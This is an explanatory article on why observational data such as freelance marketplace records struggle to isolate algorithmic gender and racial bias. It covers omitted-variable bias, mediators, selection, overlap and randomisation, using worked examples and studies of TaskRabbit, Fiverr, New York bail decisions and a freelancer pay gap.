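# Confounding in marketplace and other observational data as an obstacle to measuring algorithmic bias

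## Why marketplace data cannot isolate the effect of gender

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats groups of people, as when hiring software ranks women below equally able men. Much of the evidence about it comes from observational data, which are records of what a system did in ordinary use, without intervention by researchers. Freelance marketplaces, websites where clients hire self-employed people for single projects, collect many such records. A typical profile lists a name, occupation, price, ratings and past jobs, and an algorithm sorts the profiles whenever a client searches.

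Confounding makes marketplace records hard to interpret. Gender is correlated with occupation, experience, price and reputation, and each of those also affects who gets work. A gap between men's and women's results may come from gender or from something correlated with it, and the records can look identical either way. An invented marketplace, small enough to check by hand, shows how this happens.

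### An 18-point gap from a rule that ignores gender

The marketplace has 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The men are 800 software developers and 200 translators, and the women are 200 developers and 800 translators. An algorithm that does not use gender as an input shortlists 40% of the developers and 10% of the translators, perhaps because clients want more software than translation.

| | Men | Men shortlisted | Women | Women shortlisted |
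|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 800 | 320 | 200 | 80 |
| Translators | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

An analyst with only names and shortlists would find that 34% of men and 16% of women were shortlisted. Women on this platform do get fewer chances, but the rule did not use gender.

An 80/20 gender split is not unusual in an occupation. Men made up 80.5% of the European Union's information technology specialists in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *ICT specialist employment in Cyprus dips gender gap persists* (2026). Women made up 72% of interpreters and translators in the United States in 2024, according to Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*. The split can be wider on platforms. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a large European marketplace where about 90% of full-stack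 developers (programmers who build both the visible side and the server side of a website) have male first names, while most writers of search-optimised text have female first names.

Regression gives the size of the gap exactly. A regression predicts an outcome from other variables, and the coefficient on a variable is the predicted change in the outcome when that variable rises by one unit and the others in the regression stay put. Let F be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let D be 1 for a developer and 0 for a translator. A "long" regression with both variables reproduces all four shortlist rates:

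shortlist rate = 0.10 + 0 × F + 0.30 × D

Now leave occupation out. Since 80% of men and 20% of women are developers, the average of D is 0.80 − 0.60 × F, and putting that in place of D gives the "short" regression:

shortlist rate = 0.10 + 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.60 × F) = 0.34 − 0.18 × F

So the coefficient on gender has gone from 0 to −0.18, and the general rule is:

short-regression coefficient = true effect + effect of the omitted factor × its difference between groups

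−0.18 = 0 + 0.30 × (−0.60)

Econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, proves it as a fact of linear algebra that holds for any data set, however the data were generated. An analyst who has data on the omitted factor can compute the distortion exactly, but the algebra can't show whether the long regression omits something else. Calling the long regression's coefficient the "true effect" requires the further assumption that the controls capture every relevant difference between the groups.

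The distortion can also hide a bias. Suppose the algorithm raised women's shortlisting rate by 18 percentage points in each occupation. Women's rates would be 58% and 28%, compared with 40% and 10% for men, but the overall rate would be 34% for both women and men. If the increase were 5 points, women would do better than men in each occupation but worse overall (21% against 34%), a reversal called Simpson's paradox.

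*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform. Overall, men's and women's results were statistically indistinguishable, but in mid-salary vacancies women made the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate.

### Confounder or mediator

A confounder is a factor that influences the outcome and is linked to the attribute under study but is not caused by it. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a medical example. Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of patients, and a small puncture succeeded in 83%. Yet surgery did better both for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors used it more often on large stones, which were harder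 to treat. Of patients with large stones, 77% had open surgery, compared with 24% of patients with small stones. The treatment could not affect the size a stone had beforehand, so stone size is a confounder, and patients should be compared within each size.

Occupation is harder to handle because gender may influence it, for example if schools, parents and employers steer girls away from programming. Since occupation influences the shortlist, it is then a mediator, a factor through which an attribute has part of its effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also reprints the best-known example of this difficulty, admissions to graduate study at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. Among applicants to the six largest departments, more than half the men but only about 7% of the women had applied to the two that admitted over 60% of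 their applicants. Within departments the differences were mostly small, and in one of those two departments women did better than men (82% against 62%). *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) treats the choice of department as a mediator. The admission figures alone are not enough to decide whether to count the path through departments, because that depends on whether one thinks the path justifiable.

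The records cannot show whether occupation is a confounder or a mediator. The product 0.30 × (−0.60) = −0.18 is the same either way, but it is an error to remove if occupation is a confounder and an indirect effect of gender if occupation is a mediator.

The effect being measured depends on what "gender" means as a cause. Nobody can say what it would mean to change a freelancer's gender today and leave the rest of her life the same, but changing the name on her profile is easy. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, therefore treat a decision-maker's perception of the attribute as the cause. Perceived gender is what a client or an algorithm infers from a name, a photo or a declared field.

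Occupation can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on which effect of gender is being measured. A freelancer already has her occupation when a search is run, so the perception of her gender in that search cannot have caused it. Occupation is a confounder for the effect of perceived gender, but it comes after the experience of growing up and working as a woman, so it is at least partly a mediator of that experience's effect.

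### What controlling for occupation answers, and what it hides

The total effect of an attribute includes its effects through mediators, while the direct effect is what remains with everything else held fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, connects the direct effect to American employment law by citing *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 appeals court ruling. The court held that the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race or sex and everything else been equal. Adding occupation to the regression answers a similar question, whether the algorithm treats a woman like a man in the same job. In the invented marketplace it does, so the coefficient of 0 is the correct answer.

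The same regression does not show why 800 of the women are in the job with the 10% shortlist rate. Pearl gives the example of a law that forbids employers to ask about gender. If nothing else revealed an applicant's gender, any remaining preference for one sex would be the indirect effect, the part that operates through factors such as qualifications. In the invented marketplace, such a law would leave the full 18-point gap in place, because the algorithm already lacks information about gender.

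Some economists think that studies of discrimination should not control for occupation, because occupation may be a result of discrimination. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, illustrates the dispute with a small model of wages. In the model, a person's occupation and education depend on group preferences, with strength γ, and on discrimination during schooling and career choice, with strength λ. Regressing wages on gender and occupation recovers discrimination in wage-setting, provided the model is right. Regressing occupation on gender recovers only the sum γ + λ.

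In the invented marketplace, that sum is −0.60. If discrimination accounts for all of it, it also accounts for the whole 18-point gap, though the discrimination happened years before anyone joined the platform. If half of the sum comes from preference, discrimination accounts for 9 points. The platform has no data that could distinguish these cases, and the distinction between preference and discrimination is itself unclear. The textbook notes that about 90% of American firefighters are men, that this may reflect a genuine preference, and that the preference may come from cultural institutions one could call discriminatory.

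Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, ask researchers to state whom they regard as equally qualified. Their example is the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs and applied the rule to Black and white employees alike, so a comparison of employees with the same schooling would have shown no difference in treatment. The Court still found discrimination, because the diploma had no bearing on the work and unequal schools had left fewer Black workers with one. In marketplace data, researchers could likewise compare men and women in the same occupation or men and women who had the same ability at sixteen, and under the second comparison the 18 points might well count as discrimination.

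Even the direct effect need not be a single number. If the algorithm took 10 points off women's scores among developers and none among translators, the direct effect would be −10 for developers and 0 for translators. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. Pearl's "natural" direct effect, which here is the average change in men's scores if their applications were treated as women's but their occupations stayed the same, is −8, because 80% of men are developers. The same calculation with the women's occupations gives −2. A regression with gender and occupation as separate terms would give −5. All of these are correct, and a study that reports "the effect of gender, controlling for occupation" has chosen one of them, often without saying so.

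### People missing from the records

Selection bias arises when data exist only for some people. For example, clients rate only the freelancers they hire. Suppose half the men and half the women on the platform do five-star work and the rest do four-star work, and clients hire both kinds of men equally but only the five-star women. The average rating would be 4.5 for men and 5.0 for women. An analyst could mistake this gap for favouritism towards women, when it results from clients holding women to a higher standard.

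Court records have the same gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, study bail decisions in New York City, where pretrial misconduct can be observed only for defendants whom a judge released. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* describes the same problem in wage studies, where researchers see earnings only for people who took a job because the offer was high enough.

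Controlling for a mediator can introduce selection bias. The textbook's example is a puzzle about American births in 1991. Infants of smokers died more often than infants of non-smokers, yet among infants of low birth weight, the smokers' infants died less often. This does not show that smoking protects infants, because a non-smoker's baby that is born very light is probably light for some other reason, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Controlling for occupation can cause the same problem. If women become developers only when they are exceptionally good, while men of average ability also become developers, then the female developers will be better on average than the male ones. Equal shortlist rates would then be a sign of unfair treatment of women, but the regression would estimate the effect of gender as 0.

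Gaebler and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes measure discrimination despite selection. For example, police may have been prejudiced in deciding whom to arrest, but a researcher can still measure discrimination in prosecutors' decisions to charge those arrested if the data include the information the prosecutors had. Similarly, a study of a marketplace's ranking algorithm can start from the people who signed up, though its findings won't apply to people who never did.

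### Why more data does not always help

A larger sample does not correct for the omitted factor. With two million freelancers instead of two thousand, the short regression would still give an estimate of −0.18, with a tiny margin of error.

The half a million entries in the Barcelona audit include candidates' gender, age, education level, sector and salary band, but not their skills or work experience, and gender is missing from 24% of entries. The agency also keeps no record of the candidates whom the platform's search left out. The lower rate for women in mid-salary vacancies could come from the staff, the search software or differences in experience, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

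Even when the data include occupation, controlling for it makes the gender estimate less precise, because the comparison rests on people in the less usual job for their gender. Ding gives the loss as the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in gender that the other variables predict. Variance here measures how far an estimate would scatter from one sample to the next. In the invented marketplace, with its 80/20 split, the correlation between gender and occupation is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so R² is 0.36 and the variance of the gender estimate is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56. With a 95/5 split, the correlation is 0.90, R² is 0.81, and the factor is 5.3. To match the precision that 2,000 people would give if gender and occupation were unrelated, the analyst needs about 3,100 people at 80/20 and about 10,500 at 95/5.

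A larger sample can make up for that loss as long as some women are developers and some men are translators. When every developer is a man and every translator is a woman, R² is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The data then lack overlap, the presence of comparable people from both groups at each combination of the other attributes. No sample size fixes this, because there are no men and women in the same occupation to compare.

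Controlling for more variables makes it harder to find comparable men and women. Sorting the freelancers by two occupations, ten bands of experience, ten bands of price and five levels of rating gives 1,000 possible combinations, 500 of them for developers. The 200 female developers can fill at most 200 of those, so at least 300 contain no woman. A regression will still produce an estimate for gender, but it does so by extending its fitted line across the combinations without women, where the result depends on the assumed shape of the line.

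D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe the general dilemma in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Researchers add variables to make it more believable that they have left out nothing important, but each addition makes overlap harder to satisfy. They prove that, under a strict version of the overlap condition, the average difference between the two groups' variables must stay within bounds that tighten as the number of variables grows. One way out, which Gaebler and colleagues use, is to keep only the region where both groups are present. The result then describes only the people in that region, who may be unusual on a segregated platform.

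### What randomising changes

Randomising an attribute means letting chance decide its value. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of the same 2,000 profiles, putting a woman's name on it for heads and a man's for tails. About 500 of the 1,000 developer profiles now carry women's names, as do about 500 of the 1,000 translator profiles. The algorithm shortlists about 25% of the profiles with women's names and about 25% of those with men's names, so the gap disappears. In the formula, the difference in occupation between the groups shrinks from −0.60 to about 0, so the bias from omitting occupation is also about 0. The coin toss is also unrelated to experience, price, writing style and everything else in the profile, including things that researchers did not record, which control variables cannot guarantee. Chance imbalances remain, but they shrink as the number of profiles grows, and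 because the odds of the coin are known, a researcher can calculate how large a gap luck alone would produce.

Economists used this method on human employers long before anyone tried it on algorithms. In an experiment that *A First Course in Causal Inference* reanalyses, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to fictitious résumés and sent them to employers in Boston and Chicago. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names (235 of 2,435) and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names (157 of 2,435). Because the names were assigned at random, the rest of the résumé cannot explain the difference.

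Randomly assigning gender or race measures only the direct effect of perceived gender or race on one decision. It cannot show why women work as translators, because the experiment deliberately breaks the link between gender and occupation. Critics of the résumé studies add that the effect of a name may differ from the effect of actually being Black. Hoffmann and colleagues, who built freelancer profiles from every combination of a set of attribute values (a full factorial design), accept that their profiles do not represent the platform's real population. They gain internal validity, the ability to isolate the cause being studied, but lose some external validity, the ability to generalize beyond the study.

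## Search rankings on TaskRabbit and Fiverr

In 2017 Hannák, Wagner and colleagues published *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, to their knowledge the first study of racial and gender inequality on such sites. They had no access to company data, so in late 2015 they used software to copy about 13,500 public worker profiles and record the workers' positions in search results. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, where people in American cities hire help with cleaning, moving and errands, and Fiverr, where clients around the world buy online services such as banner designs and translations.

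TaskRabbit published links to all its workers' profiles, so the team collected all 3,707 and then searched every task category in the ten largest cities. Fiverr was too large to collect in full, so the team picked a random subcategory from each of nine main categories, which yielded 9,788 workers.

Workers on these sites did not report their gender or race, so the team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to label the profile photos. Two people labeled each photo, and they agreed on 88% of the TaskRabbit photos and 85% of the Fiverr photos. Most disagreements were about whether a face was white or Asian. The labels record perceived gender and race, which suits the question because customers see the same photos. But 12% of TaskRabbit workers and 56% of Fiverr workers had no label, many of them because they had uploaded no photo or a picture of something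 other than a person.

### What the regressions showed

The team ran regressions that controlled for the experience and activity shown on workers' profiles. On TaskRabbit the controls included completed tasks, year of joining and recent activity. On Fiverr they included response time, year of joining and the length of the worker's self-description. The coefficients below compare women with men, and Black and Asian workers with white workers. An asterisk marks a coefficient that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

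| Outcome | Women | Black workers | Asian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit: number of reviews | −0.087* | −0.051 | 0.092 |
| TaskRabbit: rating | −0.041 | −0.306* | −0.068 |
| TaskRabbit: search position | −0.066 | −0.076* | 0.283* |
| Fiverr: number of reviews | 0.062 | −0.481* | −0.011 |
| Fiverr: rating | 0.175* | −0.450* | −0.222* |

A positive number means more reviews, a better rating or a place nearer the top of the list. The coefficients for reviews are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.087 means that a woman had e^(−0.087) = 0.92 times as many reviews as a comparable man, or 8% fewer. Without controls, women on TaskRabbit had 44% fewer reviews than men, with an average of 33 compared with 59. On Fiverr, Black workers had 38% fewer reviews than comparable white workers. The rating gap between white and Black workers on TaskRabbit was reliable but tiny, with averages of 0.98 and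 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1.

The search results are harder to interpret. The coefficient for all women, −0.066, is too small to distinguish from zero. A second regression, which let the effect of gender differ by race, gave −0.468 for white women and −0.428 for Black men, both compared with white men. Black women had an additional interaction term of +1.3, for a total of −0.468 − 0.428 + 1.3 = +0.404, which placed them above white men with similar records. The average for all women had hidden these opposite effects. In Northeastern University's *Researchers find racial, gender bias in online freelance marketplaces*, study co-author Christo Wilson said that both white and Black women ranked below everyone else, but the coefficients do not support this for Black women.

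The researchers called these results "somewhat confusing" and ran the regression again for each city. The coefficient for women had a magnitude of 1.46 in New York. It had the opposite sign in San Francisco and Chicago, with magnitudes of 0.90 and 0.52, and was close to zero in Los Angeles. It is hard to tell which cities favoured women, because the coefficient for length of membership has the opposite sign in all four city regressions from the one in the pooled regression. This suggests that the city regressions counted positions from the other end of the list. Either way, the sign of the coefficient for women differs between cities, and it should have been the same everywhere if TaskRabbit's software had a general rule that marked women down.

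On Fiverr, none of the variables predicted search position, whether the researchers used a worker's average position or whether the worker appeared in the top 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The researchers concluded that Fiverr was sorting by something unrelated to perceived gender or race. That may be right, but the regressions did not explain any of the ranking, so they are weak evidence about how it worked.

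### What the profiles left out

Hannák and colleagues call their results correlations and list several factors they could not observe. Each factor could produce a gender gap in search position even if the software treated women's and men's profiles the same way.

Location is one possible confounder in TaskRabbit's search rankings. Customers must enter an address to see workers. Suppose a city has 100 male and 100 female workers, and 60 of the men but only 40 of the women live near the address entered. If the software lists nearby workers first, the top half of the list will be 60% men. A search from the other side of town would put 60% women in the top half. The gap the researchers measured in each city may depend partly on which addresses they entered, so New York could differ from San Francisco even if the software worked the same way in both. The researchers raise a similar concern about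 reviews. If customers hire only within their own town, and most workers there are of one race, the result can look like a racial preference.

The researchers also did not know who was searching. Wilson gives the example of a personal shopper. If 95% of the customers looking for one were men, male shoppers might rank higher because of the customers' choices. If customers of each sex hired someone of their own sex 60% of the time, men would get 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 59% of the bookings, and software that ranked by bookings would put men first. With equal numbers of male and female customers, the bookings would split evenly. One could still call the customers biased, but the ranking would only reflect their choices.

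The team also could not measure the quality of the work. More than half of TaskRabbit's workers had a perfect rating, so ratings could not distinguish good workers from excellent ones. The company might also track something more precise, such as how often customers hire the same person again. If male shoppers did slightly better on that measure, any resulting difference in rank would appear in the regression as an effect of gender. Of the idea that men might be better shoppers, Wilson said, "I absolutely don't believe that's true, but I can't control for it."

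Finally, the ranking formula was secret. Taskrabbit's *How Search Ranking & Tasker Analytics Work*, a guide for workers updated in 2024, lists some of the factors. Workers rank higher if they accept and complete tasks they are offered, and may rank lower if they refuse more tasks than others in their city. The company also advises them to keep their calendars open and charge close to its suggested rates. The formula may have been different in 2015, but the regression had no data on refusals, availability or price. If women refused more tasks because they were wary of entering strangers' homes, they might rank lower. Differences in what men and women charge, the subject of the next section, could have a similar effect.

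Kesha (2024) explains in *Understanding the Fiverr algorithm*, a post on Fiverr's community site, that the platform personalises search results based on each user's buying behaviour. A researcher who scrapes the results therefore sees only one version of the ranking.

### How biased reviews can affect a ranking that does not use gender

The researchers thought it unlikely that TaskRabbit had deliberately designed its software to favour any group. They suspected that the software used customer behaviour, such as ratings, reviews and clicks, and so reflected customers' biases.

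Suppose a ranking formula adds half a point for each completed task and one point for each review, and does not include gender. A man and a woman have each done 40 tasks equally well, but he has 30 reviews and she has 27 because customers review women a little less often. He scores 20 + 30 = 50 and she scores 20 + 27 = 47, so she appears below everyone who scored between 47 and 50.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, give a general rule for scores that are weighted sums like this one:

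gap in score = sum over all inputs of (weight of the input × gap in the input between equally qualified people)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0 + 1 × (−3) = −3. The gap can also grow, because a higher position brings more invitations, according to Taskrabbit, and completing those tasks further improves the worker's position.

However, this explanation does not fit the study's rank regression very well, because the regression already controls for the number of reviews and the average rating. If the software simply counted reviews, a man and a woman with 27 reviews each would get the same points for them, and the coefficient for women would be about zero. The −0.468 for white women must therefore come from something else, such as clicks, the wording of reviews or a factor unrelated to feedback. Controlling for reviews also removes the effect of biased reviews on ranking, so the regression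 could not detect that effect even if it were large.

### When controls do isolate discrimination

Gaebler and colleagues give a condition under which a comparison with controls does measure discrimination by a particular decision-maker. They call it subset ignorability, and write it as

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Z is the gender that the decision-maker perceives, and X stands for the control variables. M = 1 restricts the comparison to people who reached the decision, here the workers who appeared in the search results. Y(z) is the outcome a worker would get if the decision-maker perceived gender z. Each worker has two such values, Y(woman) and Y(man), but researchers observe only one. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

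In words, among workers with the same control variables, those perceived as women and those perceived as men would have got the same results on average if the decision-maker had perceived them all alike. If this holds, and there is overlap, the effect of perceived gender is

sum over all x of (average outcome of women with X = x − average outcome of men with X = x) × (share of people with X = x)

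In the previous section's invented marketplace, X is occupation and half of the people are developers, so the sum is (40% − 40%) × 0.5 + (10% − 10%) × 0.5 = 0, which is the correct answer.

The condition requires researchers to measure only the factors that affect the decision and also differ between men and women with the same values of the control variables, as in the omitted-variable bias formula. Availability might be such a factor on TaskRabbit if women were free on fewer days than men with the same record.

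Gaebler and colleagues simulated the effect of omitting one factor from an analysis. In their model, prosecutors decide whether to charge people based partly on police reports. They created 10,000 data sets of 100,000 people for each of 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias. When the analysis included the reports, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time, as they should. Without the reports, they contained it 1% to 30% of the time. The asterisks in the TaskRabbit results mark statistical significance, which accounts only for chance, so they don't rule out this kind of error.

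Researchers can also calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to change their conclusion. Using records of 34,871 felony arrests, Gaebler and colleagues estimated that prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women. A missing factor that explained as much as the suspects' criminal history could not have reversed the sign of this estimate, but one that explained as much as the alleged offence nearly could have. The TaskRabbit estimate is more fragile, because dividing the data by city changed its sign.

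### Why timing matters

Control variables should be determined before the decision-maker perceives the person's gender, because otherwise they may be mediators. A police report is complete before the prosecutor reads it, so researchers can hold it constant when they study the prosecutor, but not when they study the police.

The TaskRabbit rank regression controls for workers' completed tasks, ratings and joining dates, all of which predated the software's ranking of them in December 2015. But its controls are incomplete. The pooled version omits city, task category, price, availability and refusals. It also omits the "Elite" badge, which TaskRabbit gave to very active workers with 98% positive reviews, though the researchers had recorded the badge and used it in their other TaskRabbit regressions.

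The researchers looked at four task categories separately (handyman work, moving, party planning and shopping), and women typically ranked lower than men in all four. The gap was widest for party planning and narrowest for moving. This makes it less likely that the choice of category alone explains why women ranked lower, but the comparison does not adjust for experience.

The regression on the number of reviews fails the timing test, because a worker's reviews and completed tasks had both built up over years of decisions by many customers. Suppose customers hired women half as often as equally good men but reviewed everyone at the same rate. A man might complete 40 tasks and get 20 reviews, while a woman completes 20 and gets 10. A comparison of men and women with the same number of completed tasks would show no gap in reviews, although customers were discriminating in hiring. On the real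 site, the controls reduced the gap from 44% to 8%. They may have corrected for differences in experience that customers did not cause, or hidden discrimination in hiring.

A study of individual customers' choices would avoid this problem. When a customer opens a list of workers, each worker's record up to that day is fixed, even if earlier customers were biased. But a public profile does not show which customers saw a worker and chose someone else.

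### Ratings exist only for workers someone hired

On Fiverr, women had slightly better ratings than men, especially in databases and web analytics. In databases, where women were 14% of the workers, they averaged 3.5 and men 2.8. The researchers connected this with the theory that women must be exceptionally productive to succeed in fields dominated by men. That would be the selection effect from the previous section's five-star example, but customers may instead have rated women more generously, and it is impossible to tell which from the ratings.

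The average ratings also seem to reflect both the quality of the work and whether anyone had rated it. Fiverr's ratings run from 1 to 5, but the median for workers without a photo was 0, so the data probably count unrated workers as zeros. White workers averaged 3.3 and Black workers 3.0, with medians of 4.8 and 4.6. If every rated worker had a rating of exactly 4.8, these averages would mean that about 69% of white workers and about 63% of Black workers had been rated. A difference in the share of workers with ratings could then explain the whole gap between the averages.

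People who had closed their accounts before late 2015 are missing from the data. The researchers could not tell whether there were fewer women than men because fewer had joined or because more had left. If the women who left were the ones customers had treated worst, the site would look fairer in the data than it was.

### A way around selection in New York's courts

Researchers can sometimes correct for selection when decision-makers are assigned to cases almost at random. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) does this with bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides in a hearing of a few minutes whether to release the defendant until trial. Researchers can observe misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, only for defendants who are released.

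The economists used 595,186 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 268 judges. A rotating calendar assigned the judges to shifts, so whether people arrested at the same time and place came before a strict or lenient judge was nearly random. They trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict misconduct, without giving it their race. They set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the city's actual release rate.

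To find out whether the algorithm treated equally risky Black and white defendants alike, the economists needed to know what share of defendants of each race would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. They could have measured this from the cases of a judge who released everyone, because her defendants would be close to a random sample, but no judge was that lenient. For each race, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct.

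They used the same method to estimate the share of defendants who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm recommended for release, which was 22.6% of white defendants and 21.3% of Black defendants. The algorithm therefore recommended release for 65% (22.6/34.6) of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only 49% (21.3/43.6) of the Black defendants who would.

The gap was much smaller for defendants who would not commit misconduct. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about three-quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points. An estimate based only on released defendants would have been 1.2 points lower, so selection mattered little in this case, though the economists could not have known that without the correction. Arnold,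 Dobbie and Hull (2022) similarly studied the judges' own decisions and attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to unequal treatment of equally risky defendants.

The method depends on extending the trend beyond the judges in the data. A straight line gives a gap of 8.6 points and a quadratic curve gives 8.0, so the choice makes little difference here. A more basic problem is that a new arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the measure of misconduct is biased, and the method does not correct for that.

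Arnold and colleagues say that using their approach elsewhere requires near-random assignment of decision-makers and a way to measure the qualification of the people selected. Marketplaces seldom meet either requirement. Customers choose workers from a list ordered by software and are not assigned to them by a calendar, as judges are to defendants. A customer usually hires one person for a job, so no customer is comparable to a judge who releases nearly everyone. The usual measure of a worker's quality is a rating from the customer who hired them, whereas a missed court date does not depend on the judge's opinion of the defendant.

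TaskRabbit's "Quick Assign" feature let a customer name a time and a price and accept any available worker. If the company had assigned these jobs at random, their ratings would not have depended on whom customers chose to hire, and would have covered workers whom customers might otherwise have passed over. Customers could still have rated women and men differently for the same work. Researchers would also have needed the company's records to know which jobs it had assigned through Quick Assign.

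## The gender pay gap on a freelancing platform

Hannák and colleagues had no data on prices, refusals or the jobs workers tried to get. *Skills, Job Application Strategies, and the Gender Wage Gap* (Teutloff, Stenzhorn and Kässi, 2025) uses data on most of this from a large American freelancing platform that wished to remain anonymous. The data included the skills freelancers listed, the projects they applied for, the hourly rates they asked for on their profiles and what clients paid them.

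Their main sample has 45,107 hourly projects completed between 2015 and 2021 by 11,570 men and 11,855 women based in the United States. It excludes fixed-price projects because the platform does not track working time on them. Freelancers did not state their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names, using census and Social Security records, and kept only freelancers whose names belong to one gender at least 90% of the time. They checked 300 of the names against profile photos, and the inferred gender matched for about 97%.

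Men earned $42.16 an hour on average and women $30.58. The women were slightly better educated, but they did different work. Writing made up 33% of women's projects and 17% of men's, while software development made up 6% of women's and 21% of men's. Average pay was about $56 an hour in IT and networking, where under 10% of workers were women, and about $20 in administrative support, where almost 80% were. Women also earned less than men within most categories, but there was no measurable gap in design, engineering or translation.

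### Turning 4,000 skill tags into one number

A category such as "writing" covers both grant proposals and product descriptions, so men and women in the same category may still do different kinds of work. The platform's skill tags are more specific. Clients pick the skills a project needs from a list of about 4,000 tags, such as Adobe Photoshop or Google Analytics, and freelancers pick from the same list for their profiles. The median project has four tags and the median profile has nine.

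The researchers condensed these tags into one number with a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees. A tree sorts projects into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a project needs Python and, only if it does, whether it also needs JavaScript. The tree then predicts the average pay of the projects in each final group. Because the second question depends on the answer to the first, a tree can capture cases where two skills together add more to pay than the sum of what each adds alone, which an ordinary regression on the tags would miss. The algorithm builds each tree from a different random sample of the data, so many of the trees' individual errors cancel out in the average.

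The researchers trained the forest on the tags and pay of 80% of the projects and tested it on the other 20%, where it accounted for 27% of the variation in pay. They then gave it each freelancer's own tags to calculate a "skill value", the hourly pay it would predict for a project that required exactly those skills. Among the freelancers with application records, this value was equivalent to about $34 for men and $26 for women.

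This method takes market prices as given. If clients pay little for transcription because they think of it as women's work, the forest will give transcription a low value, and the regression will attribute the resulting pay gap to skills. The researchers retrained the forest on men's projects alone and on women's projects alone, and their results hardly changed, so the skill values probably do not just reflect lower pay for women with the same tags. But men who transcribe would also earn the low rate, so this check would not reveal that a skill is undervalued.

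### From 33.6 log points to 1.8

Teutloff and colleagues measure the gap in log points, which are 100 times the difference between the average natural logarithms of two groups' pay. Log points approximate percentages only when the gap is small. The raw gap was 33.6 log points, which means that women earned 28.5% less than men (e^(−0.336) = 0.715), or equivalently that men earned 39.9% more than women (e^(0.336) = 1.399).

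The paper's abstract reports a 39.9% gap conditional on education, but that figure matches the gap with no controls. With controls for education, year and the client's country, the gap was 29.0 log points, which means women earned 25% less than men, or men earned 34% more than women.

The table shows how the gap shrank as the researchers added controls. The second column covers only the 27,698 projects for which they had the freelancer's recent applications.

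| Controls, added in this order | Gap, all projects (log points) | Gap, projects with application records (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 35.5 |
| Education, year, client's country | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| Skill value | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Experience level sought by the projects applied for | | 10.1 |
| Weekly hours, duration and number of applications | | 9.4 |
| Asking wage | | 4.2 |
| Expected pay of the projects applied for | | 1.8 |

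The study's best-known figures, 33.6, 12.6 and 1.8, come from two samples. The corresponding figures within the smaller sample are 35.5, 14.0 and 1.8, so mixing the samples makes little difference.

The application variables describe what a freelancer did in the 30 days before starting a project. Men sent 40% of their applications to expert-level projects, and women 31%. The researchers used the same random forest to estimate, from skill tags, the pay of the projects freelancers applied for. The asking wage is the hourly rate on the freelancer's profile, which averaged $70 for men and $49 for women. When the researchers used 90 days of applications instead of 30, the final gap was 0.4 log points, and with a year of applications women earned 0.6 log points more than men. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

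### The Gelbach decomposition

In the table, adding skill value closed 17 points of the gap and adding the asking wage closed about 5. Yet Teutloff and colleagues attribute about half of the gap to asking wages and less than a tenth to skills and education together. The results differ because they use a method from Gelbach's *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016). Gelbach was responding to researchers' habit of adding controls one at a time and crediting each with the change it produces. When the controls are correlated, the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are added.

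An invented example shows the problem. Let F be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let S be skill value and let A be the asking wage, with S, A and pay all on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the regression with everything in it is

log pay = constant − 0.02 × F + 0.20 × S + 0.50 × A

and that women's average S is 0.30 lower than men's and their average A is 0.40 lower. The raw gap is then −0.02 + 0.20 × (−0.30) + 0.50 × (−0.40) = −0.28, or 28 log points, of which 26 are explained.

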